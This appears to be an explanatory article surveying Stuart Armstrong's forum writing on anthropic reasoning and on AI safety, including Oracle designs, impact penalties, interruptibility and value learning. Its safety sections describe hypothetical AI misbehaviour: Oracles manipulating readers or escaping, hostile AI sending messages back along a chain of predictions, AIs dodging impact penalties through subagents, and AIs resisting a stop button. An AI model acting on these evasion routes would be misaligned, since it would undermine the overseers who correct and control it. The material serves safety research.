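# Stuart Armstrong's writing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

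## Armstrong, his forum writing and his work on anthropic reasoning

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who writes about AI safety and puzzles in probability and decision theory. His Oxford doctoral thesis was on the holonomy of projective and conformal Cartan geometries, which is roughly how a frame of reference changes after a trip around a closed loop in a curved space. He went on to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) lists his main subjects at the institute as AI safety, the mapping of humanity's partly defined values into an AI, and the long-term potential of intelligent life in the reachable universe. His work with the AI company DeepMind on machines that people can safely interrupt appeared in more than 100 media articles. He later co-founded the company Aligned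 AI. A computer-science bibliography, *Stuart Armstrong*, lists at least 25 papers between 2011 and 2025, though one, on an augmented-reality ghost-hunting game, is probably by someone else with the same name.

Armstrong has also done a lot of his thinking in public on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in March 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. Members post essays, vote on them and argue in the comments. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Writers on both sites can group related posts into a "sequence" to be read in order.

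Armstrong usually writes short posts that each present one idea, often half-finished. *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015) listed the ideas he came up with on a two-day solitary retreat devoted to inventing ways to make AI safe. He thought three-hour sessions would have worked better, but the retreat produced plenty of ideas, and he kept adding links to the post until he admitted the list was getting unwieldy. He can be blunt about the quality of work, including his own. Looking back at one of his posts, he called it more an "idea of a potential approach" than a well-made piece of theory.

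Some of Armstrong's ideas grew into larger projects. On 1 November 2011 he began a series of six posts with *Anthropic decision theory I*, in which he announced a near-final paper on the same subject. Almost ten years later, Armstrong (2021) gathered the posts into a sequence, *Anthropic Decision Theory*. The posts had a small audience that argued about them a good deal. The first received 22 points and 34 comments, and the fourth received 3 points and 24 comments.

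### Utility functions, reward functions and value learning

Armstrong's writing on AI uses a few terms throughout. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each available action and picks the action with the highest total. This description covers even some agents meant to settle for "good enough". A reader once suggested building such an AI by having it maximise only the chance that its utility U exceeds some threshold u. Armstrong replied that this AI would still be an expected utility maximiser, because it would maximise the expected value of a new utility V that equals 1 when U is above u and 0 otherwise.

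A reward function is the score that training pushes a learning agent to maximise. Designers have to compute it from something they can measure, so it is usually a proxy for what they care about. Armstrong gives the example of a trading bot that learns to make money. In the bot's original setting, money is a proxy for people's ability to satisfy their preferences, but it may not remain a good one elsewhere.

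In value learning, an AI infers what humans want. This is appealing because nobody can write out in full what humans want, but the evidence usually fits several different sets of values. In Armstrong's example, people want an AI to preserve a world with happy people in it, and they explain this by showing it videos of happy people. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy, or that its teachers want more videos of happy people. The second reading matches the training better. Showing it another thousand videos would not help, because each of them fits both readings.

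### Sleeping Beauty

Armstrong's first large body of work was on anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about what one's own existence or situation is evidence for. For example, anyone alive can be certain of having had parents, but it is much harder to say whether being alive is also evidence of having siblings, or of the existence of billions of other people.

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows these rules, but she is never told which day it is when she wakes. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed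 heads?

"Halfers" answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new when she does. They use the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world, then treats herself as a random pick from the observers who exist in that world. This gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails-and-Monday and 1/4 to tails-and-Tuesday. "Thirders" answer 1/3. They use the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which Beauty treats herself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, across all the possible worlds. She cannot tell the three possible awakenings apart, so each gets 1/3.

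Suppose someone tells Beauty it is Monday. A thirder moves from 1/3 to 1/2 for heads, which is what most people expect of a fair coin. A halfer who updates in the normal way has to move from 1/2 to 2/3, which is odd. SSA also treats Beauty as a random pick from a "reference class" of observers, and the choice of class can change the answer. SIA avoids both problems but has a strange consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with the Presumptuous Philosopher. In this thought experiment, physicists are about to test two equally plausible theories, one on which the universe holds a trillion observers and one on which it holds a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since by SIA the larger universe is almost certainly the real one.

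Armstrong initially supported SIA, and in 2009 he argued for it on LessWrong by changing a thought experiment in small steps. A hundred people wake in a hundred rooms, one with a red door on the outside and 99 with blue doors, so each should be 99% confident of being behind a blue door. Then a coin is tossed, and the person behind the red door is killed if it lands heads, or everyone behind a blue door if it lands tails. Everyone has a one-half chance of dying whatever the colour of their door, so a survivor has no reason to move from 99%. Armstrong then moved the killing earlier and earlier, until the victims die before waking and finally never exist at all. If no step justifies a change, the answer is still 99%, which is the answer SIA gives. Some readers objected to the step where people learn the rules only after the killing. They said that from then on only survivors can ask the question,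 so the answer should drop to 50%. Armstrong acknowledged the objections and proposed two intermediate steps.

### From probabilities to decisions

By 2011 he had stopped trying to choose between the competing views. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) argued that probability is the wrong tool for these cases because what normally fixes a probability no longer gives a single answer. For example, if Beauty guesses tails at every awakening over many runs of the experiment, she is right in half of the runs and in two thirds of her guesses. Both frequencies are correct, and the concept of frequency gives no reason to prefer either.

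Beauty's behaviour cannot settle it either, because an observer cannot infer her probability from her choices. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what her own choice causes. Under evidential decision theory, she also weighs what her choice is evidence for, such as an identical copy choosing the same way. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory generally acts just like a thirder who follows causal decision theory.

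So Armstrong asked how much Beauty should be willing to pay, at most, at each awakening for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. He assumed only what all sides accept: the coin is fair, the copies are identical and will choose alike, and Beauty has a definite set of preferences.

If she wants the money for some cause, her winnings on Monday and Tuesday add up. Planning on Sunday, she sees that after heads she will buy once and lose x, and after tails she will buy twice and gain 1 − x each time. Her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2, which is positive when x is below 2/3. She therefore pays up to 2/3, just as if she thought tails had a probability of 2/3. If she instead cares about the average welfare of her copies, the gain after tails is only 1 − x, because each copy gains that amount. Her expected gain is then ½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x, so she pays only up to 1/2,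 as a halfer would.

Selfish agents are harder to classify, because "selfish" is ambiguous when there are copies. Armstrong used a variant by Bostrom that has no Sunday Beauty, in which a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. An agent who identifies with her own body does not care about a heads world in which the machine made her twin instead. She loses x with probability 1/4, is indifferent with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − x with probability 1/2. An agent who identifies with her psychology cares about whichever person exists after heads, so her calculation matches the averager's.

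| What Beauty cares about | Expected gain at price x | Most she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of all copies | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of the copies | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, identified by body | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Herself, identified by psychology | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

These agents agree about the coin and everything else in the set-up, but they pay different prices because they add up the copies' winnings differently. The reference-class problem also has a counterpart here. If an averager also cares about Ω other people who exist however the coin lands, the most she will pay is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is 1/2 when Ω is zero, 4/7 when it is one and close to 2/3 when it is large. A halfer's probability changes in the same way as the reference class grows.

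To get from Sunday's plan to what Beauty does when she wakes, Armstrong relies mainly on the principle that an agent can commit her later self to a decision, unless the later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. For the variant with no Sunday Beauty, he adds that the history of a problem does not matter if the choices and payoffs are the same. The selfish cases also need the principle that agents should choose the same way in two situations if the possible joint choices and each agent's payoffs are the same in both. This last principle is the weakest point because, as Armstrong concedes, a causal decision theorist could complain that it tacitly assumes one copy's choice should take account of the other's. He answers that selfish agents would all want everyone to follow the principle, so they can treat it as a deal.

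Anthropic decision theory (ADT) extends this to agents who are not identical. Two agents might believe, for example, that they will make the same decision. Armstrong calls this belief a "self-confirming linking" if it becomes true when both agents hold it. An ADT agent adopts such a linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy she would have chosen before learning where she is.

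This approach makes the Presumptuous Philosopher look less paradoxical. If the philosopher is selfish, he counts only his own prize from winning a bet in the large universe, however many of his copies also win, so he bets at even odds. If he cares about the total welfare of his copies, he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because a trillion trillion copies would each collect a prize if the universe is large.

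ADT treats the Doomsday argument in a similar way. That argument starts from SSA, under which a person is more likely to be one of a few humans than one of very many, so humanity will probably die out fairly soon. ADT turns this into a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if X happens, an event that ensures humanity's survival, and the other pays £1 if Y happens, an unrelated event with the same probability p. There will be Ω humans if humanity survives and a smaller number, ω, if it does not. An agent who cares about average welfare values the X coupon at p/Ω and the Y coupon at p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]. If p is one half and Ω is ten times ω, the Y coupon is worth five and a half times as much to her. She prefers it because a pound raises the average more when fewer people share it, so she acts as if she expects doom even though she gives survival a probability of exactly p.

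### What critics said was missing

The arithmetic is sound, but there is disagreement over whether it answers the question people were asking. One reader of the 2011 posts pointed out that Sleeping Beauty is a question about belief, and asked whether Armstrong had solved it or had just decided that it stopped mattering once the decision was settled. Armstrong held that it is an error to talk about the "real" odds if agents with different odds can make the same decision every time. Another reader replied that this problem isn't special to anthropic cases, since nobody can ever work out a person's probabilities from her choices without knowing her utilities. Armstrong granted the point for a single choice. He said that with enough observations one can separate utilities from the rest, but that in anthropic cases one generally can't separate an agent's probabilities from her view of how far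 her decision carries over to her copies. That seems right to me as far as behaviour goes, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Beauty has a correct degree of belief whether or not she ever bets.

Philosophers have kept trying to use bets to settle what Sleeping Beauty should believe. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) surveys these attempts ("de se" beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is). Many use Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. These mostly favour 1/3, although a halfer who uses evidential decision theory can sometimes avoid the loss. The philosopher James Shaw designed a game in which, he argues, the halfer chooses correctly and the thirder does not, under both causal and evidential decision theory. Armstrong counts the failure of Dutch books to decide between SIA and SSA among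 his strongest reasons for dropping probability here, since such arguments depend on an unstated assumption about how much each copy values the others.

The sharpest technical complaint was about selfishness. A reader argued that a selfish Beauty who follows the draft paper's rule, and then learns which room she is in, would accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. The September 2017 version of the paper distinguishes bodily from psychological selfishness. In it, Armstrong says that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can redefine it will have reasons to do so. He also acknowledges that ADT is incomplete without a fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, since agents who differ may disagree about how to divide them.

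### The later anthropic posts

In January 2019, in *Anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong withdrew his earlier claim that there are no anthropic probabilities. Suppose that either a small universe with one copy of you or a large one with N copies comes into being, with equal chance, and that this happens repeatedly. The share of your copies that live in large universes is N/(N + 1), the SIA answer. The share of universes containing you that are large is one half, the SSA answer. One can also count only the universes that contain an exact copy of you, with the same memories. The share of those that are large depends on how much the copies have seen, because different experiences make them diverge, and it matches a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning. Each share is the correct answer to a different, proper question. On this account, decision theory had given a single answer in 2011 because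 an agent's goals determine which question matters to her.

Two years later, Armstrong (2021) recommended SIA for everyday use. In *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, he argued that the Sleeping Beauty problem misleads people into thinking that anthropic reasoning is all about duplicates. If there are no exact copies of you, SIA treats your existence as an ordinary piece of evidence. You multiply each theory's prior probability by the chance it gives of your existing, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Two equally likely theories that give you a 20% and a 10% chance of existing end up at 2/3 and 1/3. Other people do not directly affect the calculation. A theory on which life arises easily gains probability because it makes your own existence more likely, and a theory on which life arises easily only on Earth gains in the same way.

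A companion post describes a coin that lands tails with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, each equally likely at the start. You see it land tails once, so the chance of tails on the next toss is 7/12. Then you learn that on heads you would have eaten poisoned cake and died before seeing the result. Armstrong argues that the chance of tails is still 7/12. Anyone who ran the experiment many times and tossed the coin again for the survivors would see tails about that often.

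A reader objected that the match with ordinary updating depends on how an outsider would learn that you exist. The update follows SIA if the outsider asks whether you in particular exist and learns that you do, but it follows SSA if the outsider picks someone at random from the people who actually exist and happens to pick you. Armstrong agreed that the process matters but said that this is true of evidence in general. The reader replied that the old dispute then becomes one about whether your own update should match that particular outsider's. The 2021 post leaves that question unsettled.

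Others have since defended SIA more strongly than Armstrong does. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* makes nearly the same case as his title, and *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every rival view has to accept the Doomsday argument and some stranger conclusions. Armstrong finds the questions that SIA answers more natural, but he still turns to decision theory when there are exact copies.

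Armstrong's other work at the institute included a study of AI forecasts with the researcher Kaj Sotala. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 paper from that project, found expert judgement a poor guide to when AI would arrive. Armstrong also studied how a civilisation could spread to other galaxies with his colleague Anders Sandberg. They concluded that a small part of one solar system's resources would be enough to start, which makes the lack of any sign of alien civilisations more puzzling. This also bears on Armstrong's anthropic posts. In 2021 he wrote that we learn much more from seeing no life on so many other planets than from seeing it on this one.

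## Safety without learning human values, 2010 to 2020

Between 2010 and 2020, Armstrong worked on several ways to make a powerful AI safe without first telling it what people value. A very capable AI can achieve a simple goal in terrible ways. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the examples of filtering spam from someone's inbox by shutting down the internet and destroying a patient's cancer by killing her. Designers can add exceptions to the goal, but the list has to grow as the AI gets more capable, until it comes close to a full account of human values. Armstrong's alternative was to limit what the AI can do, what it gets rewarded for or how much it may change the world, so that even a badly chosen goal does little harm.

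### Oracles

An Oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various methods of controlling one and found serious difficulties even with such a narrow design. Even if the AI is cut off from the internet, people can still read its answers and act on them, and an answer could persuade someone to let the AI out.

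An Oracle can also do damage when it is rewarded only for accuracy. Suppose a company's shares trade at £100 and an Oracle is rewarded for predicting the price a year from now. If it predicts zero and investors trust it, they may sell, which may bankrupt the company and make the prediction true. A self-confirming prediction like this can score better than an honest guess because the share price of a bankrupt company is very easy to predict.

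Armstrong developed two Oracle designs to deal with this. In both, the Oracle answers one question per episode, receives all its reward by the end of that episode, and does not optimize for reward in later episodes.

The counterfactual Oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer. After people ask a question and the Oracle answers, a random event with, for example, a 1% chance of happening may erase the answer before anyone sees it. If it does, an automatic system that kept a copy scores the answer for accuracy once the outcome is known. Otherwise, people read the answer and use it, and the Oracle gets zero whatever happens next.

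To see why this helps, suppose that, without interference, the share price will average £100 and typically be £10 above or below that. A perfect prediction scores 1, and each pound of error lowers the score by 0.01.

| Prediction | Expected score if people always read it | Expected score with 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.9 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| £0, which bankrupts the company if people read it | 1 | 0.01 × 0 = 0 |

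An ordinary Oracle does best by predicting zero, because that prediction ruins the company once people read it, and so comes true. The counterfactual Oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its prediction, so it does best by predicting £100.

With a smaller chance of erasure, £100 would score less than 0.009 but still more than zero, so it would remain the better prediction. Learning would be slower, though, because only the erased episodes give useful feedback. One reader worried that a long run of zeros could teach the Oracle the wrong thing. A second reader suggested leaving the episodes without an erasure out of training, and the first agreed that this would solve the problem. Another drawback is that the answer describes a world where nobody read it, which may be quite different from one where somebody did.

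The low-bandwidth Oracle must choose from a fixed list of answers. A choice among 1,000 options carries about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, which leaves little room for a manipulative message. The answer can still be self-fulfilling, but it has to be one of the 1,000 that people put on the list. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a hundred such questions would let out about 1,000 bits. Armstrong therefore thought the best questions were ones that people can split into parts, checking each answer before asking for the next. If people can check two Oracles' answers only in combination, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

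### The 2019 contest

These restrictions rule out ordinary conversation with the Oracle, so Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask it. His announcement, *Contest* (2019), gave the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. People could have the low-bandwidth Oracle name a team, fund that team and another picked at random, and reward the Oracle if its team did better over the year. With the counterfactual Oracle, they would commit to funding two random teams whenever an erasure happened and comparing them a year later. Having made that commitment, they would ask the Oracle to predict which team would beat its rivals most consistently.

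Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, and apologised for taking almost a year. He thought the best counterfactual questions asked the Oracle what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to both forums, won the $350 prize for questions of this kind. He suggested, for example, having the Oracle predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum over some future period, so that people could read the research before anyone had done it. He also shared the $350 low-bandwidth prize with another user, William_S. For that prize, Wei Dai proposed asking where to look for evidence of the most serious crime now under way, and William_S proposed asking which line of criticism of a plan for safe AI is most worth pursuing.

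Armstrong gave $150 of the remaining money to a user called cousin_it, who had found a flaw. cousin_it suggested asking the Oracle to predict a useful message that you promise to write to your past self a week from now if the Oracle stays silent. But that message could include a prediction of the following week's message, and so on, in a chain reaching far into the future. If a hostile AI emerged at the far end, it could send a message back along the chain that helps bring about its own creation. cousin_it first concluded that people shouldn't use such Oracles at all.

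Others in the thread thought this was too sweeping, and the discussion produced a partial fix. Whenever an erasure occurred for an Oracle that predicts N days ahead, everyone would stop using Oracles for N days, and insurance would compensate the customers. This would break the chain, though a hostile AI that arose within those N days could still send a message back one step. Armstrong later wrote a post analysing such messages.

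Another objection concerned whether training would produce an Oracle like this. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had proposed scoring each answer against what a person would say after asking the Oracle some smaller questions. Paul Christiano, another researcher, objected to inferring that a trained system won't manipulate people from the fact that manipulation doesn't raise its reward. He wanted an argument about which systems the training process would find. Hubinger accepted that training would probably produce a system that cares about more than the erased episodes, and that the design works only if one assumes it doesn't. Armstrong gave each of them $50 and said that Christiano's critique had improved his understanding of both their approaches.

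This is a bigger problem than the chain of messages, because the table above assumes an Oracle that maximises exactly the score its designers wrote down. In another thread, a reader objected that the counterfactual design relies on out-engineering a superintelligence, and asked what would keep the automatic scorer secure. The reply was that the objection applies to AI safety as a whole, which is true but doesn't make the scorer more secure.

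### Predicting without a reward

Christiano had also asked Armstrong whether the Oracle needs a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it does not, because a system that only guesses the next observation in a series can serve as the Oracle. Whenever an erasure happens, the system receives a special signal, e. Its task is always to predict the next observation on the assumption that e has just arrived. If no information leaks out, the probability of each possible observation after e doesn't depend on the system's prediction, so the system can't find a prediction that makes itself true.

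The counterfactual prediction is also easier to interpret, because it just describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. A self-confirming prediction could be almost anything, and nobody can tell in advance what it will be without understanding the world very well. Armstrong added that people could run the predictor with and without the assumption of erasure and compare the results to see how much a published prediction might manipulate events.

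However, it is hard to ensure that nothing leaks. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that people who lose an important answer will probably ask again in different words. If they read the second answer, the first is scored in a world that a very similar prediction has already influenced. The same thing can happen when two companies each ask a counterfactual Oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each Oracle's prediction assumes that nobody will see its own answer but that people will see the other's. The only stable outcome is a pair of self-fulfilling predictions, which the design was meant to prevent. Rubi and Johannes argue that the Oracles would have to predict a world in which no Oracle can exist, and nobody knows how to train for that. Erasing one Oracle's answer can't supply the training data, because the other Oracles still exist when the erasure happens.

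### Low impact

Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein propose letting the AI act but penalising it for changing the world much. They give the AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty that grows with the AI's impact, and μ sets the penalty's weight. They cap u but not R, so that the AI can't make up for a huge impact by doing the task extremely well.

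The baseline for R is the world in which nobody turned the AI on. To give that world a real probability, the designers could send the switch-on signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the likely future if the signal gets through with the likely future if it doesn't.

These futures will always differ, since any action moves atoms around. Small actions can also have large effects by chance. Suppose an AI gives an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this tips a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein say this shouldn't count as high impact, because many other minor events could have done the same. So they look only at differences that someone could predict.

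Their best-known proposal, "twenty billion questions", describes the world by an enormous list of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each possible combination of values has one probability if the AI is on and another if it is off. The penalty, R, is the largest gap between the two for any combination. The AI only estimates these probabilities, so nobody has to measure the quantities. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. But an AI that already controlled the world could set them all to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to stop it from gaining that control.

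Taking the largest gap is questionable. An AI could move the world from one set of a trillion equally likely combinations to a completely different trillion, and R would still be only one in a trillion. Adding up the gaps would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula might work, and they offer several other measures. Under one of them, an AI counts as low impact if someone would need a great deal of data from the future to tell whether it had ever been on. But as printed, that formula gives a higher R to an AI that is harder to detect, so it would need to be reversed to serve as a penalty.

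The AI also has to be useful, so one could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI starts to act. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is safe, because a single reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting at all, since people would talk about anything an AI visibly did, and that talk could affect the economy or the future of AI.

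They get around this by making specific exceptions. Suppose the AI picks one of a thousand stocks if it is on, and a random process picks one if it is off. The designers have the AI compare only worlds in which the chosen stock is the best of the thousand. Without the AI, the random process picks the best stock one time in a thousand, so such a world isn't strange, and the AI has to keep everything else close to it. The AI therefore makes picking the best stock much more likely, but isn't allowed to change anything else.

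In the asteroid example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it, but saving the planet is far too large an impact for a single low-impact AI. The designers build two AIs, Alice to work out the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob to work out the vertical one. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, however unlikely those are. In those worlds the laser misses even if her coordinate is right, so giving the right coordinate has little impact and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both are in fact on, and the laser hits the asteroid. Neither has a reason to slip something dangerous into its coordinate, because that would have a large impact even with the other AI off.

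This works only while the two AIs can't observe each other. If they were robots that could walk around, each would have to act as though the other were off while watching it work, and nobody can say what they would do. The paper lists other problems too. The AI calculates R with its own probability estimates, so changing how it makes those estimates could change the penalty. Many low-impact AIs might also have a large impact together. There is a patch for that, but Armstrong and Levinstein want a proof that no further problems exist, since people stop patching an idea "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

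### Subagents

Armstrong himself raised one of the main later objections to impact penalties, which is that an AI could undermine them by using a subagent, a second AI that it builds or adapts to act on its behalf. He wrote several posts about this in February 2020. He thought the posts were messy and that people hadn't understood them, so he combined them into *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

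Armstrong's main target was attainable utility preservation, a method by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. It penalises an AI for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals, which is meant to stop it from gaining power. The penalty measures only that AI's abilities, so a powerful subagent could hold them steady, for instance by restraining the first AI, while remaining free to do a great deal itself. In an *Appendix* on how a subagent could become powerful, Armstrong argued that it would have many ways to keep the first AI's expected rewards fixed and so keep the penalty very low. His own twenty billion questions penalty would not prevent the AI from building a subagent either, but the AI would gain less from doing so, because that penalty depends on changes in the world rather than on what one AI can do.

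Turner maintained that impact measurement has a fairly simple conceptual solution, which he set out in the sequence *Reframing Impact*. Three days after Armstrong's combined post, Turner published a post on whether his method could scale to superhuman AI. His position is compatible with Armstrong's, because limiting an AI's power may be the right idea even if a formula that measures one agent's power leaves a loophole.

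On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Victoria Krakovna said that a useful impact penalty probably can't do without human values. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where whether it matters that a robot disturbs the bucket depends on what people want from it. Armstrong also came to think that low impact needs some information about human values. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the existing proposals and still found the concept hard to formalise.

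### Indifference and interruption

The oldest of these ideas is utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in a 2010 technical report. An AI that expects to lose reward when someone presses its stop button has a reason to keep people from pressing it. Armstrong's solution was to give the AI extra reward equal to what it would lose. If a robot expects 10 points for carrying on and 2 for stopping, it receives 8 extra points when someone stops it. It then gains nothing by blocking the button or tricking someone into pressing it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

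The compensation handles a single interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong looked at AIs that people interrupt repeatedly during learning. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want it to fetch boxes.

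Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as part of its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value as its reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. The estimate doesn't depend on what the robot actually does next, so being forced to stop doesn't lower it. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so the robot learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong proved that unmodified Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so after a small change, which is to update its estimates with an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

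"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, can be safely interruptible in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This counts against the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off. The result describes long-run behaviour, though, and interruptions must at first have some chance of not happening, so that the agent can still explore. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite world in which every state remains reachable, so no mistake is permanent. The whole approach assumes that the designers have already written a correct reward function.

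Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the approach extends to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, classes one such method, policy gradient, as unsafe in its usual form, along with Sarsa. This gap is significant because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

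### Siren worlds

In 2014 Armstrong described a danger that remains even if an AI never lies and never acts without permission. Suppose people ask it to show them possible futures, each with a plan for bringing it about, and they approve the one they like best. A malicious AI could do harm just by choosing what to show them. It could offer a "siren world", a future that looks irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides something terrible.

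The malicious AI serves only to show that such worlds are possible. If they are among the options, a powerful search for the most attractive future can find one without any malice being involved. People can inspect only some features of a future. A world that is good throughout has to use some of its resources on features they never inspect, while a world that is good only on the surface can use everything on the features they do. The superficially good world will therefore tend to look better, and a search that covers more futures is more likely to find an extreme case. More careful inspection raises the standard, but the search then selects for futures that pass that inspection.

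Armstrong advised searching less hard. People could first limit the options to futures they have independent reasons to trust, or they could accept one that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A decent future has a reasonable chance of passing a modest test, and a search that stops once a future passes is much less likely to select one that only looks good.

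## From an impossibility result to the 2019 research agenda

Limiting what an AI can do only postpones the question of what people want. By 2017 Armstrong was also working on how an AI could learn a person's values from evidence about them.

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. This can be more useful than copying the behaviour, because a program that has inferred someone's goal may be able to achieve it better than she does. But the program needs an assumption about how well she pursues her goals. Most methods assume that people always choose the best action, or that they usually do and make only random mistakes. Real mistakes are often systematic. If a woman misses her train every morning because she underestimates the walk to the station, a program that treats all mistakes as random will infer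 that she likes missing trains.

### Behaviour fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program can't learn both a person's values and her irrationality from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a planner-reward pair: a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. A pair fits her if p(R) = π. They assume that the program already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her.

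Suppose she picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing herself. All of these pairs fit:

| Reading of her | Reward for making the sandwich | Reward for stabbing herself | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Makes the sandwich whatever the rewards are |

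The same trick works for everything else she does. Any reward function fits her behavior, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces π. An AI can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall from the best possible result at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong had made the same point about a much simpler agent in an October 2017 post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. Perhaps it wants to press the first button, and the switch is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys. All three interpretations are consistent with the agent's complete program,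 which anyone can read.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and Armstrong at first thought this might work here. He and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. The program for each pair in the table is the policy's program plus a line or two, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

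A reasonable pair needs more information because it has to separate the person's mistakes from her wishes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and their judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Someone who knew the whole policy would still have to add this information.

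Simplicity can't even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

The proofs cover the absurd pairs and the minus signs, for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair is more complex, but leave this as a conjecture because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. When Armstrong reposted his 2017 piece a year later in a series on value learning, the researcher Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties used in machine learning, though he thought those would probably fail too.

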